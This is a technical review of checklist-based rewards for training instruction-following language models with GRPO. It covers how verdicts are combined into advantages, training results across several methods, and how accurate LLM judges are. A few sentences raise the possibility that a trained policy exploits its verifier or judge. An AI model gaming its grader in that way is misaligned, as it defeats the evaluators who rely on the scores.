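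| Letter | Word limit | Closing phrase | Formal tone | Persuasive | Constraint reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.000 | 1.68 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.625 | −0.15 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.500 | −0.76 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | −0.76 |

The mean constraint reward is 0.656 and the standard deviation is 0.205. (This divides by the number of responses. Some code divides by one less, which gives smaller advantages in a group of four but makes under 2% difference in a group of 32.)

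B earns more than half of the available credit, yet training makes it slightly less likely because A raises the group's average. If the other three letters had all scored 0.5, B's advantage would have been 1.73. *SetGRPO* (2026) points out that responses in a group share one center and one scale, so each advantage depends on all the rewards. The advantages determine only how heavily each response counts. The change to the policy also depends on the text of the responses, so making C and D less likely may affect B wherever the letters share wording.

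In the version of GRPO that *Focal Reward* (2026) describes, every token (a word or part of a word) in a response gets the same advantage, so the update makes B's correct closing phrase less likely along with its slang. The policy can learn which parts were good only by comparison across responses. A, B and D all end with the correct phrase, and their advantages add up to 0.76, so on balance the phrase becomes more likely.

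C and D get identical advantages even though they have little in common. Four constraints with three levels allow 81 combinations of verdicts but only nine different averages, and 19 of the combinations average 0.5. A formula in *Rubric Dropout* (2026) makes it possible to see what the averaging hides. Before the division by the standard deviation, and apart from a constant, the advantage of response $i$ is

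$$u_i = \sum_k w_k\,(s_{k,i} - \bar{s}_k)$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of constraint $k$, $s_{k,i}$ is the verdict on it for response $i$, and $\bar{s}_k$ is the group's average verdict on it. With equal weights of 1, C loses 0.375 on the word limit and 0.375 on the closing phrase, which the other three letters get right. It breaks even on tone and gains 0.125 on persuasion. D gains 0.125 on each of the formal requirements, then loses 0.5 on tone and 0.375 on persuasion. Both add up to −0.625.

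The formula also implies that a constraint every response meets has no effect on the update, and that constraints with equal weights can have unequal influence. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) shows how unequal influence can arise with verifiers that give continuous scores. Even if the verifier correctly separates met from unmet constraints, the gap between the two scores may be wide for one constraint and narrow for another. Three-level verdicts fix this gap at 1, but verdicts on some constraints still vary more than others within a group. In this example, the verdicts on tone range from 0 to 1 and those on the word limit only from 0.5 to 1, so tone does more to separate the letters' rewards.

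Now suppose the verifier instead marks C's tone as fully met. C's constraint reward rises to 0.625, equal to B's, and the advantages become 1.67, −0.33, −0.33 and −1.00. C benefits, as it should, but training now also pushes B down about twice as hard and D about a third harder, although their letters and verdicts haven't changed. A single verdict, right or wrong, therefore affects the update for every response in the group.

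### Other ways to combine verdicts

The plain mean is the default, but researchers have tried several alternatives. The table gives the advantages of the same four letters under six rules. It applies every rule to three-level verdicts, so it doesn't reproduce the results of the original methods, some of which use yes/no verdicts or 0 to 100 scores. "Form" means the word limit and the closing phrase.

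| Rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 1.68 | −0.15 | −0.76 | −0.76 |
| All-or-nothing | 1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Full reward for strict success, otherwise half the mean | 1.73 | −0.44 | −0.64 | −0.64 |
| Weighted mean, form counts double | 1.50 | 0.12 | −1.27 | −0.35 |
| Each constraint normalized separately | 1.02 | 0.06 | −0.79 | −0.29 |
| Hierarchy, form essential | 1.31 | 0.26 | −1.49 | −0.09 |

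RIFL, the method of He and colleagues, gives a reward of 1 if the verifier answers yes to every criterion and 0 otherwise. This removes trade-offs between criteria, so formality can't make up for a missing argument. It also gives B, C and D the same reward of 0. If the policy hadn't written A, every reward in the group would be 0 and the policy would learn nothing from the group.

Dash and colleagues use the plain mean in their basic method. In their algorithm for a policy that grades itself, a response that passes every item gets 1, and any other response gets $\beta$ times the share of items it passes. They don't give a value for $\beta$; the table uses 0.5. With a smaller $\beta$, fixing the last fault in a nearly perfect letter raises its reward more. The scaling matters only in groups where at least one response passes every item. Without A, every reward is multiplied by $\beta$, and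 dividing by the standard deviation cancels it, so the advantages are the same as under the plain mean. The rule therefore works like a plain mean until the policy starts to produce responses that pass every item, and then becomes stricter.

Importance weights let some constraints count more than others. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the standard formula for yes/no verdicts:

$$R = \text{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}\right)$$

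A negative weight marks a behavior to avoid. The clip keeps the result between 0 and 1, so two responses with different but heavy penalties can tie at 0. RLCF, the method in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, takes the same kind of average but has no negative weights.

With weights of 100 for each formal requirement and 50 for tone and persuasion, D scores 0.67 and moves ahead of C. C scores 0.5 under any weights because all its verdicts are the same. If tone and persuasion have the higher weights instead, D falls to 0.33, but B falls to 0.5 and ties with C. Weights change how much meeting one constraint can make up for missing another, but they don't prevent it. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* objects that a response can still make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting enough easy ones. It proposes grouping criteria that must all hold and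 scoring each group as one item, so that trade-offs are possible only between groups.

Another option is to normalize each constraint's scores within the group before adding them up. *BalCapRL* (2026), which trains models to caption images, proves that adding first gives many different trade-offs the same advantage, while normalizing each reward separately generally gives them different advantages. For the four letters, normalizing first puts D well ahead of C. Every letter except C fully meets the formal requirements, so the scores on them vary little, and dividing by a small standard deviation turns C's half-point losses into large ones. Whether this is desirable is debatable, because a rare slip on an easy constraint is heavily penalized, and a user who cared about persuasion would probably prefer C.

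Of these methods, RLR3 grades most like ACE-RL, since its judge also gives scores of 0, 0.5 or 1. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses it to train models that answer questions about images. Programs score the criteria that have a definite answer, such as the text on a sign. Those scores can bunch together, so that a transcription with one mistake and one with ten may both score above 0.9. RLR3 therefore stretches each criterion's scores within the group. If all the scores are above a threshold, it stretches them over the range from 0.5 to 1, so 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00 become 0.5, 0.75 and 1. If all are below the threshold, RLR3 stretches them over the range from 0 to 0.5, so the best response in a bad group can't get full credit. The paper doesn't state the threshold. If it is 0.5, which the method treats elsewhere as the boundary of failure,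 the stretching leaves three-level verdicts unchanged and wouldn't help ACE-RL.

RLR3's rule also uses a hierarchy, with rubrics that divide criteria into essential and additional ones. The reward is a weighted sum of all the scores, but it drops to zero if the response fails any essential criterion (a score below 0.5) or only partially meets two or more of them. Faults such as endless repetition or mixed languages also reduce it to zero. If the formal requirements are essential for the bus letter, C gets zero because it half-meets both, while B and D keep their 0.625 and 0.5. If all four constraints are essential, only A gets any reward, although a letter that half-met one constraint and fully met the rest would also keep its reward. The reward therefore depends heavily on the model that writes the rubric and decides which criteria are essential.

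The two halves of the rule can also combine to give a very good response a reward of zero. The hierarchy uses the stretched scores, so a transcription that scores 0.90 on two essential criteria, in a group where others score 1.00, ends up with 0.5 on both, which counts as two partial failures.

All these rules except the groupings and the hierarchy treat criteria as unrelated, but *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) argues that criteria often depend on one another. If one item is whether the letter argues for the route and another is whether the argument cites local facts, a letter with no argument can't deserve credit for the second item, but a flat average will include whatever credit the verifier gives. The paper's method, GEAR, links the criteria in a graph and adjusts each score based on the criteria it depends on, then adds the scores up. *Rubric Dropout* instead makes the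 reward less dependent on any one criterion by leaving out a random selection of criteria for the whole group. This breaks the tie between C and D on individual updates, but in both directions, because D wins when tone is left out and C wins when the word limit is left out.

### Which rule trains the best policy

He et al. tested this directly in an experiment they call preliminary. They compared three rewards for training Llama 4 Maverick: all-or-nothing, the fraction of criteria met, and a hybrid that averages the two (the same as Dash et al.'s rule with $\beta = 0.5$). The scores are the percentage of responses that met every criterion in each part of their benchmark, AdvancedIF.

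| Reward | Complex instructions | Carried context | System prompts | Reported average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60.7 | 51.0 | 42.4 | 51.4 |
| All-or-nothing | 66.4 | 56.4 | 51.5 | 58.1 |
| Fraction of criteria met | 49.8 | 64.4 | 46.5 | 53.6 |
| Hybrid | 55.7 | 53.3 | 49.5 | 55.7 |

All-or-nothing has the best average by a clear margin, but the other two are harder to compare. The hybrid's reported average is 55.7, but its three scores average 52.8. The reported average is identical to the first score, so one of the two is probably a copying mistake. If the average is wrong, the hybrid did worst of the three. If the first score is wrong, it should be about 64.3, and the hybrid did nearly as well as all-or-nothing on complex instructions.

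The fractional row is also odd. As reported, the policy trained with that reward scores 11 points lower than the untrained model on complex instructions and 13 points higher on carrying instructions over from earlier in a conversation. The two scores may have been swapped, because every other model in the paper scores higher on complex instructions than on carried context. Swapping them back would leave the average at 53.6, but the result would be a small improvement instead of a large loss on one skill and a large gain on the other.

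He and colleagues offer two explanations for their result. One is that the all-or-nothing reward pushes the policy to meet every criterion, which is what the benchmark measures. This is convincing, but it limits the finding, because a benchmark that counted the share of criteria met might have favored the fractional reward. The other is that the fractional reward may be noisier, since the verifier can be wrong about individual criteria. That seems less likely, because if the verifier wrongly withholds one "yes" on a list of eight criteria, a perfect response loses an eighth of its fractional reward but all of its all-or-nothing reward.

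The starting policy also matters. Llama 4 Maverick already met every criterion on about half of the benchmark's prompts, so if the training prompts were similar, most groups would have contained both successes and failures. ACE-RL trains much smaller models to write texts of thousands of words, and its verifier's prompt sets a high bar for the top grade. Responses that earn the top grade on every criterion are probably rare there, so an all-or-nothing reward might leave the policy with very little to learn from.

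The RLR3 experiments don't help in choosing a rule, because none of them measures what the stretching or the hierarchy contributes on its own. Yu and colleagues compare the whole method with ordinary rewards for correct answers. Their ablations (experiments that remove one component at a time) vary only whether the grading model can see the image or the correct answer, and whether a program checks what it extracts.

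*From Structure to Validity* (2026) varied the rule for combining scores while keeping the criteria and verdicts fixed. It compared importance weights from 1 to 5 with another weighting scheme, applying both to a flat list and to criteria arranged in a tree. Neither the tree nor the alternative weighting consistently improved results, and the paper concludes that the design of the criteria matters more. But it tested these rules for evaluation, not training. A rule that hardly changes which finished answers score highest can still change training a lot, because GRPO turns small differences in reward into large differences in advantage.

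### Why the rewards in a group must differ

If every response in a group has the same reward, every $R_i$ equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (The standard deviation is also zero, so training code usually adds a small constant to it to avoid dividing by zero.) The group then contributes nothing to the update, whether the responses are all perfect or all terrible. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) therefore calls for a GRPO reward that varies whenever responses differ in quality and preserves partial credit instead of reducing it to pass or fail.

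All-or-nothing rewards are the most likely to tie. If the policy achieves strict success with probability $p$, and its attempts are independent, the chance that all $G$ responses get the same reward is

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

For a hard prompt with $p = 0.01$, the chance that every response fails is 72% with 32 responses and 92% with 8, the group size in Dash et al. and Yu et al. At $p = 0.05$, the chances are 19% and 66%. Partial credit avoids most of these ties because 32 failed responses will rarely all fail to the same degree.

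Partial credit helps much less once the policy is good. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) found that all the rewards in a group tied in 4.56% of groups during training, almost always because every response met every criterion. That method updates its rubrics as the policy improves, so a fixed checklist might stop distinguishing between responses sooner. None of the six rules in the table can help at that point, since they all give equal rewards to responses with full marks on every criterion. The remedy has to be harder prompts or more demanding checklists.

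Yu and colleagues remove easy questions before training. The untrained model answers each question eight times, and they keep the question only if at least one answer gets no credit on an essential criterion. This cuts one of their datasets, ViRL, from 38,870 questions to 9,551 and lowers the untrained model's average score from 0.82 to 0.42. The filter keeps questions that the model always gets wrong, and these can produce ties at zero.

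Chen and colleagues found that checklist rewards varied more within a group than holistic rewards did, as measured by average standard deviation. They attribute the difference to biases in holistic judgments, which lead a grader to score good and bad responses within the same narrow range. Qwen3-8B did both kinds of grading, so the difference doesn't come from a better grader.

GRPO divides by the standard deviation, however, so a larger one is no benefit in itself. If a holistic grader gave the four letters 0.90, 0.8625, 0.85 and 0.85, the spread would be a tenth as wide as with the checklist, but the advantages would be the same. A narrow spread is still a problem, because a grader that uses round numbers will give many responses the same score, and the remaining differences may be no larger than the grader's random errors. An error of 0.05 hardly matters when the rewards have a standard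 deviation of 0.2, but when the standard deviation is 0.02, it can reverse the order of the responses, and dividing by 0.02 then magnifies the error.

The magnification is greatest when a group is almost tied. If $G - 1$ responses have the same reward and one has a different reward, that one's advantage is $\sqrt{G-1}$ or $-\sqrt{G-1}$, however small the difference. In a group of 32, the size of that advantage is 5.57, more than three times A's advantage in the worked example. Suppose 32 letters all meet every constraint, and 31 are within 20% of the target length while the last is 21% off. The last letter's total reward is 0.9975 and the others get 1. Training would push that letter down with an advantage of −5.57 because it is a couple of words too long.

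## What training on checklist rewards has achieved

Despite the flaws in the arithmetic of checklist rewards, policies in all five main studies follow instructions better after training on the verdicts than before. It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from the checklist, because training with the same verifier and no checklist often produces a good part of it.

The five methods differ in almost every component:

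| Method | Policy | Verifier | Verdicts | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE-RL | Qwen2.5 (1.5B, 3B, 7B), Qwen3 (1.7B, 4B) | Qwen3-8B | Three levels per constraint | GRPO |
| Soft-RLVR | Command R7B | GPT-OSS-20B or 120B | Yes/no per constraint | GRPO |
| RLCF | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and programs | 0 to 100 per constraint | Preference pairs |
| VerIF | TULU 3 SFT, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | QwQ-32B and programs | One yes/no for all soft constraints | GRPO |
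| RIFL | Llama 4 Maverick | Fine-tuned Llama 4 Maverick | Yes/no per criterion, all must pass | Reinforcement learning |

Only ACE-RL uses three-level verdicts, so most of the evidence comes from its relatives.

### A test with known answers

Soft-RLVR is the version of Dash and colleagues' method in which a separate, fixed model does the grading. It offers the clearest test because programs can check every constraint in its 56,339 training prompts, which use the same 25 constraint types as IFEval. The main training runs use these programs only to score the finished policy, while a comparison run uses them as the reward.

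| Reward | IFEval | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 73.89 | 87.60 | 35.67 |
| Checklist, 20B verifier | 84.20 | 89.60 | 39.33 |
| Checklist, 120B verifier | 85.00 | 90.20 | 40.00 |
| Programs | 88.92 | 87.80 | 36.83 |

The programs raise the IFEval score by 15.0 points, and the checklist rewards raise it by 10.3 and 11.1. Imperfect checklists and verdicts together therefore produce about 70% of the gain from a perfect reward.

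The last two columns are mathematics tests, which Dash and colleagues included to check that the policy didn't lose other skills. The scores rose slightly, although AIME has only 30 problems, so a gain of four points is about one problem. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, did worse on mathematics. Imitating GPT-OSS-120B brought the policy to 81.93 on IFEval but cut its MATH500 score to 83.60.

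Small differences between these runs, such as the 0.8 points between the two verifiers, could easily be chance. IFEval has 541 prompts, so a score near 85% has a standard error of about 1.5 points from the choice of prompts alone. Dash and colleagues also tried several learning rates and reported the best run for each setting. Neither issue is large enough to cast doubt on a gain of ten points.

### Better checklists or better verifiers

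The same study separates the two sources of error by varying one while holding the other fixed. These are IFEval scores after 200 training steps instead of 500:

| Source of the checklists | 20B verifier | 120B verifier |
|---|---|---|
| The untrained policy | 75.07 | 80.97 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.41 | 84.00 |
| The true constraints | 85.90 | 86.58 |

Replacing the policy's own checklists with DeepSeek-R1's adds 7.3 points with the smaller verifier and 3.0 with the larger. Switching to the larger verifier adds 5.9 points with the policy's checklists, 1.6 with DeepSeek-R1's and 0.7 with the true constraints. A strong verifier can apparently make up for some faults in a checklist, likely in part because it also reads the instruction and can work out what a badly worded question was meant to check.

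At this stage of training, the model trained with the programs as its reward scores 87.20. Training with DeepSeek-R1's checklists and the smaller verifier gives a score 4.8 points lower, and replacing those checklists with the true constraints recovers 3.5 of those points. On this data, then, errors in the checklists lower the score more than errors in the verdicts do. But IFEval's constraints are explicit and objective, and errors in the verdicts may well matter more for constraints such as a formal tone or a persuasive argument.

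A verifier can also be too weak to help at all. When the untrained policy, Command R7B, graded responses against DeepSeek-R1's checklists, training left the score at 73.83, no better than at the start. Command R7B's own checklists were poor but usable, and training with them raised the score by seven points when the 120B verifier did the grading.

RLCF provides more evidence that checklists matter. Its candidate-based lists, which a model writes after seeing good and bad answers, produced a policy that met every constraint in 75.3% of cases on FollowBench, a benchmark that adds constraints one at a time. The policy trained with lists written from the instruction alone did so in 72.8% of cases, and its IFEval score fell slightly below its starting value. On InFoBench, the two policies scored about the same (84.1 and 84.3). Candidate-based lists therefore seem better for training, although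 direct comparisons of the lists gave conflicting results about which kind was more complete.

Grading with QwQ-32B took about 80% of the time in each training step, so Peng and colleagues tried a verifier with 7 billion parameters instead. The policy's IFEval score dropped from 84.5 to 77.1. They then fine-tuned the small verifier on about 130,000 of QwQ-32B's gradings, which raised the policy's score to 80.0. The fine-tuned verifier needs one GPU instead of eight, so it is a reasonable compromise for a laboratory with little hardware. The choice of verifier made little difference on CFBench, where the policy scored 72 with QwQ-32B, 72 with the small verifier before fine-tuning and 70 after.

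### Long-form writing

ACE-RL reports the largest gains, but its tests have no known correct answers. WritingBench contains 1,000 writing tasks in six domains, from academic papers to advertising, and a fine-tuned language model grades each response against criteria written for that task. Arena-Write has 100 requests from real users. Another language model compares each response with answers from six strong models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, and the score is the percentage of comparisons won.

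Chen and colleagues compare ACE-RL with holistic grading by the same verifier, Qwen3-8B:

| Policy | WritingBench: before | Holistic | ACE-RL | Arena-Write: before | Holistic | ACE-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 44.58 | 61.25 | 75.68 | 3.4 | 30.2 | 47.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 54.07 | 70.34 | 77.52 | 8.0 | 43.5 | 52.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.04 | 70.28 | 78.57 | 15.6 | 43.7 | 58.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, thinking | 69.30 | 76.07 | 79.88 | 35.6 | 54.6 | 58.4 |
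| Qwen3-4B, thinking | 72.43 | 79.65 | 82.56 | 38.9 | 60.2 | 67.7 |

ACE-RL beats holistic grading for every policy on both tests. Its average advantage on WritingBench is 7.3 points, and it is much larger for the weakest policy (14.4) than for the strongest (2.9). Holistic grading alone accounts for well over half of the 7B policy's gain on WritingBench. Supervised fine-tuning on LongWriter, a collection of long example texts, brought that policy only to 62.11.

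The absolute scores are harder to believe. After training, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy scores 75.68 on WritingBench, slightly above GPT-4o's 75.46. Such a small model is very unlikely to write as well as GPT-4o in general. The benchmark probably rewards something narrower that ACE-RL trains, such as covering everything a request calls for. WritingBench and ACE-RL both use a list of criteria written for each instruction. The WritingBench grader agrees with people more than 80% of the time, but agreement may be lower on responses from a policy trained to satisfy similar lists.

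Arena-Write may favor ACE-RL because its judge, Qwen3-235B-A22B, also prepared ACE-RL's training data, including the checklists. If this model is biased about what a thorough answer should cover, ACE-RL trains the policy to match that bias and the benchmark then rewards it. The holistic baseline never uses the checklists, so it can't benefit in the same way.

The best evidence against this worry is a human comparison. On requests from Arena-Write, Chen and colleagues had people compare the ACE-RL-trained Qwen3-4B with its untrained version and with the version trained by holistic grading. People preferred the ACE-RL version to both, so it's unlikely that the gains appear only when Qwen models do the grading. However, the paper's main text doesn't say how many raters there were or how often they agreed, and the comparison covers only one of the five policies.

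It is also unclear whether the holistic baseline had a length reward, which makes up half of ACE-RL's total reward. The baseline's description covers its prompt and grader but doesn't mention one. If the baseline had none, some of the difference in results may come from the length reward rather than the checklist.

WritingBench scores length separately, which gives a rough check on whether the length reward explains most of ACE-RL's lead. For the 7B policy, the lead is 8.1 points on the length criteria, 7.6 on style and 7.0 on format. These leads are similar, so ACE-RL isn't simply better at hitting a word count. But the length reward could still explain most of the lead, because a response of the right length has room for more content, which could raise the other scores.

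### Everyday requests and harder instructions

RLCF trains on real conversations, few of which resemble a benchmark. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, its policy improved on all five benchmarks. Scores rose from 78.1 to 84.1 on InFoBench and from 71.4 to 75.3 on FollowBench, but only from 77.3 to 78.6 on IFEval. No other reward in the comparison improved every score. For example, the preference-trained reward model Skywork lowered scores on IFEval and FollowBench.

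The title nevertheless overstates the result. On AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to ordinary requests, the Skywork policy won 44.8% of comparisons and the RLCF policy 36.2%, while the starting model won 33.5%. Skywork was also slightly ahead on Arena-Hard, a similar test with harder requests. Checklists were the better reward for meeting constraints but no better than a good reward model for producing answers that judges like. In the conference version of the paper, RLCF also improves Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B.

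RLCF did worse when it started from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which has had no training in following instructions. The resulting policy met every constraint on FollowBench 51.7% of the time, compared with 55.8% for a policy trained to imitate answers from WildChat. A policy probably needs to produce some fairly good responses before it can learn much from comparisons between them.

Peng and colleagues used VerIF to train TULU 3 SFT, a model that had learned only by imitation. They compared the result with a stronger baseline, TULU 3, which other researchers trained from the same model using about 271,000 preference pairs and a program-based reward. The VerIF-trained model scored higher on IFEval (84.5 against 79.7) and on SysBench, which tests how well models follow system prompts (54.7 against 48.9). The two tied on CFBench at 72, and TULU 3 scored higher on FollowBench (70.3 against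 68.6). VerIF also raised the IFEval score of a second policy, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, from 59.9 to 75.6.

One of the VerIF experiments shows why a reward needs to cover soft constraints, which programs can't check. When Peng and colleagues rewarded only the hard constraints, which programs can check, the policy rose from 68.4 to 74.7 on IFEval but fell from 63 to 59 on CFBench, which covers a wider range of constraints. When they rewarded only the soft constraints, it reached 76.2 on IFEval and 73 on CFBench. Rewarding soft constraints therefore improved the policy more on IFEval's hard constraints than rewarding hard constraints did. This is surprising, but the policy had many more soft constraints to learn from, since they make up 78% of the constraints in the training data.

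RIFL is the only one of the five to train a very large policy, Llama 4 Maverick, whose score on AdvancedIF rose from 51.4 to 58.1. GPT-5 scored 77.9. The judge was o3-mini rather than the verifier used in training, so the gain is less likely to come only from the policy exploiting that verifier.

The policy's other gains are smaller. Its score rose from 37.4 to 40.3 on MultiChallenge, a test of 273 long conversations, which is an improvement of about eight conversations. On IFEval, where it had almost no room to improve, its score went from 89.9 to 90.0. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the only baseline is the untrained model. Surge AI, a data company, supplied the prompts for both training and AdvancedIF, so that benchmark probably favors RIFL a little. RIFL also uses an all-or-nothing reward, so its result is evidence for training on verdicts but not for averaging them.

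### Checklists against holistic grading

Three of the studies trained the same policy with the same grader both with and without a checklist, which is the fairest way to measure what the checklist adds.

| Method | Policy | Grader | Test | Holistic | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE-RL | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B | WritingBench | 70.28 | 78.57 |
| RLCF | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-72B | InFoBench | 76.1 | 84.1 |
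| RLCF | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-72B | IFEval | 75.2 | 78.6 |
| Soft-RLVR | Command R7B | GPT-OSS-20B | IFEval | 80.80 | 84.20 |
| Soft-RLVR | Command R7B | GPT-OSS-120B | IFEval | 85.58 | 85.00 |

The checklist does better in every comparison except the last, which is close to a tie. Dash and colleagues conclude that splitting an instruction into parts helps most when the verifier's overall judgments are noisy, which their theory also predicts. If so, checklists will help less as verifiers improve.

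The other two studies don't clearly show this pattern. RLCF's grader is ten times the size of its policy, and the checklist still helps a lot. On both tests, holistic grading left that policy slightly worse than it was before training. RLCF also uses programs to check some items, but without them it still beats holistic grading on FollowBench, 73.8 to 70.3. Chen and colleagues repeated two of their comparisons with a smaller grader, Qwen3-4B. For the 1.5B policy, the checklist's advantage fell from 14.4 points to 11.7 with the weaker grader, the opposite of what Dash and colleagues would expect. For the 4B policy, it rose slightly, from 2.9 to 3.6.

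Differences between the benchmarks may explain part of the disagreement. WritingBench and InFoBench both score responses against a list of criteria, so they suit a policy trained on checklists. IFEval also counts individual constraints, but they are few and explicit, so a strong grader can track them without a written list. GPT-OSS-120B, which reasons at length before it answers, may also in effect make its own checklist. Nobody has yet run the same comparison with a very strong verifier on long, open-ended writing, where a checklist should help most.

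### Comparing results across studies

IFEval scores are available for four of the five methods, with gains of 16.1 points for VerIF, 11.1 for Soft-RLVR, 1.3 for RLCF and 0.1 for RIFL. These differences mostly reflect the training prompts and starting policies, so the gains are a poor basis for ranking the methods. Soft-RLVR trains on IFEval's own constraint types, and VerIF's data contains many length, keyword and format constraints. RLCF's real conversations contain far fewer of these, and RIFL's policy started close to the maximum score.

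Papers can report different scores for the same model on the same test, so comparisons within a study are much more reliable than comparisons between studies. The untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct met every instruction on 72.5% of IFEval prompts in the RLCF paper and 71.5% in the VerIF paper. The differences can be larger for models that reason before answering. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* notes that one widely used version of the test checks the reasoning as well as the answer, so a model can fail for using a forbidden word while reasoning. When the test covered only final answers, the paper's method scored 78.2 and EvoLM scored 77.6, and neither figure is comparable with EvoLM's originally published score.

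*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) uses rubrics written by experts both to evaluate models and to reward them. Surge AI reports that training on 1,000 examples with such rubrics raised Qwen3-4B's score on held-out rubrics from 57.9% to 73.4%, within half a point of a model about 60 times its size. The company warns that such a test has the same authors, task templates and judge as the training data, so it can't show whether the policy has learned to exploit the judge.

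Other researchers let the rubric change during training. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes EvoRubrics, which trains the policy and the rubric generator together, and two methods that alternate between training the generator and training the judge. It also covers methods that rank responses against one another when their rubric scores are nearly tied, which is a problem in GRPO.

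Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) remove the verifier in *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation*. They show the rubric to a copy of the policy, then train the original policy, which does not see the rubric, to imitate that copy. They report that this matches GRPO without any grading during training, although GRPO can still do better in some settings when it has a stronger verifier. If this result holds up, some of the benefit of checklist training comes from information in the checklist that a policy can learn without verdicts.

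## How accurate and repeatable the verdicts are

Most checklist methods still need a verifier, so their rewards are only as good as its verdicts. A good verdict is accurate, meaning it matches the one a careful person would give, and repeatable, meaning the verifier would give it again on a second run. A verifier can have either property without the other. For example, one that always rates slangy letters to the city council as formal is repeatable but inaccurate about tone.

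### Testing one verdict at a time

*MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, May 2026) tests language model judges' verdicts on single constraints, whereas most tests of such judges use an overall score or a choice between two responses. Its labels, "yes", "partial" and "no", correspond to ACE-RL's three grades, so it provides the most direct evidence on how well models apply such a scale.

It contains 141 instructions with 653 constraints, drawn from InFoBench and a harder test called ComplexBench. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, wrote one response to each instruction. Lee and colleagues chose a small model because a strong one would meet nearly every constraint and leave the judges few failures to find. Human annotators then labelled each constraint "yes" if the response clearly satisfied it, "no" if the response clearly violated or omitted it, and "partial" only if there was clear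 evidence that the response met part of it.

One instruction asks for two grammatical sentences without the letter "e". The response is "Sunlight glows on a still pond. A fox hops near a lone tree." It gets a yes on having two sentences, a no on avoiding "e", and a yes on grammar.

To check the labels, three annotators independently labeled a tenth of the instructions. Their agreement was high, with a kappa of 0.88 (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect). But that sample had only about 65 constraints, of which perhaps three were partial, so the kappa is little evidence of whether people agree on the middle grade.

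Lee and colleagues tested seven judges, four of them both with and without reasoning before the answer. Each judge received the whole list of constraints in one call, as in ACE-RL, but returned only the labels, without a written analysis of each constraint.

They measured correctness by accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the human label, and by macro-F1, which gives the three labels equal weight. They also measured three kinds of instability:

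- **Repeats:** The judge grades the same response five times with an identical prompt, sampling its words at random. A constraint counts as changed if any of the five verdicts differs from the others.
- **Reworded prompts:** The constraints appear in a different order or format, or the sections of the prompt change places.
- **Reworded responses:** The response is lightly paraphrased or rearranged in a way that should not affect any label. People checked 282 such rewrites and kept 201.

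For the last two, the judge ran at its least random setting, and Lee and colleagues counted how often a verdict differed from the original. The first row of the table is a hypothetical judge that always answers yes.

| Judge | Reasoning | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Changed in five repeats | Changed by new prompt | Changed by reworded response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | – | 85.0% | 0.31 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
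| GPT-5.2 | Off | 77.5% | 0.592 | 9.5% | 9.0% | 7.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | On | 80.9% | 0.616 | 14.7% | 8.6% | 7.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Off | 82.1% | 0.607 | 5.7% | 6.4% | 5.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | On | 82.8% | 0.637 | 5.2% | 6.2% | 4.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Off | 82.2% | 0.585 | 2.9% | 5.7% | 4.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | On | 84.8% | 0.603 | 14.1% | 7.2% | 7.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Off | 85.5% | 0.518 | 7.4% | 5.6% | 3.8% |
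| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | On | 83.6% | 0.569 | 14.8% | 6.7% | 7.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | On | 85.8% | 0.598 | 6.6% | 2.9% | 4.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Off | 85.3% | 0.529 | 24.2% | 6.3% | 3.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | – | 77.0% | 0.441 | 35.4% | 10.5% | 4.5% |

### Why accuracy misleads

Of the 653 human labels, 555 are "yes", 65 are "no" and 33 are "partial". A judge that always answered "yes" would therefore be 85% accurate and perfectly repeatable without finding a single failure. Only three of the eleven real runs are more accurate, and the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gets about five more constraints right. Yet the always-"yes" judge would be worthless as a verifier, because it would give every response the same constraint reward.

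A judge that always answers "yes" gets a low macro-F1 because its F1 scores for "no" and "partial" are both zero. The real judges also rank differently by macro-F1 than by accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning has the highest macro-F1, although its accuracy is below 85%. It finds more of the failures but also marks down constraints that the annotators considered fully met.

The other judges with lower accuracy also withhold credit that responses deserve. GPT-5.2 without reasoning gives about 147 wrong verdicts, but only 98 constraints in the benchmark have a label other than "yes", so at least 49 of its errors must be on constraints labeled "yes".

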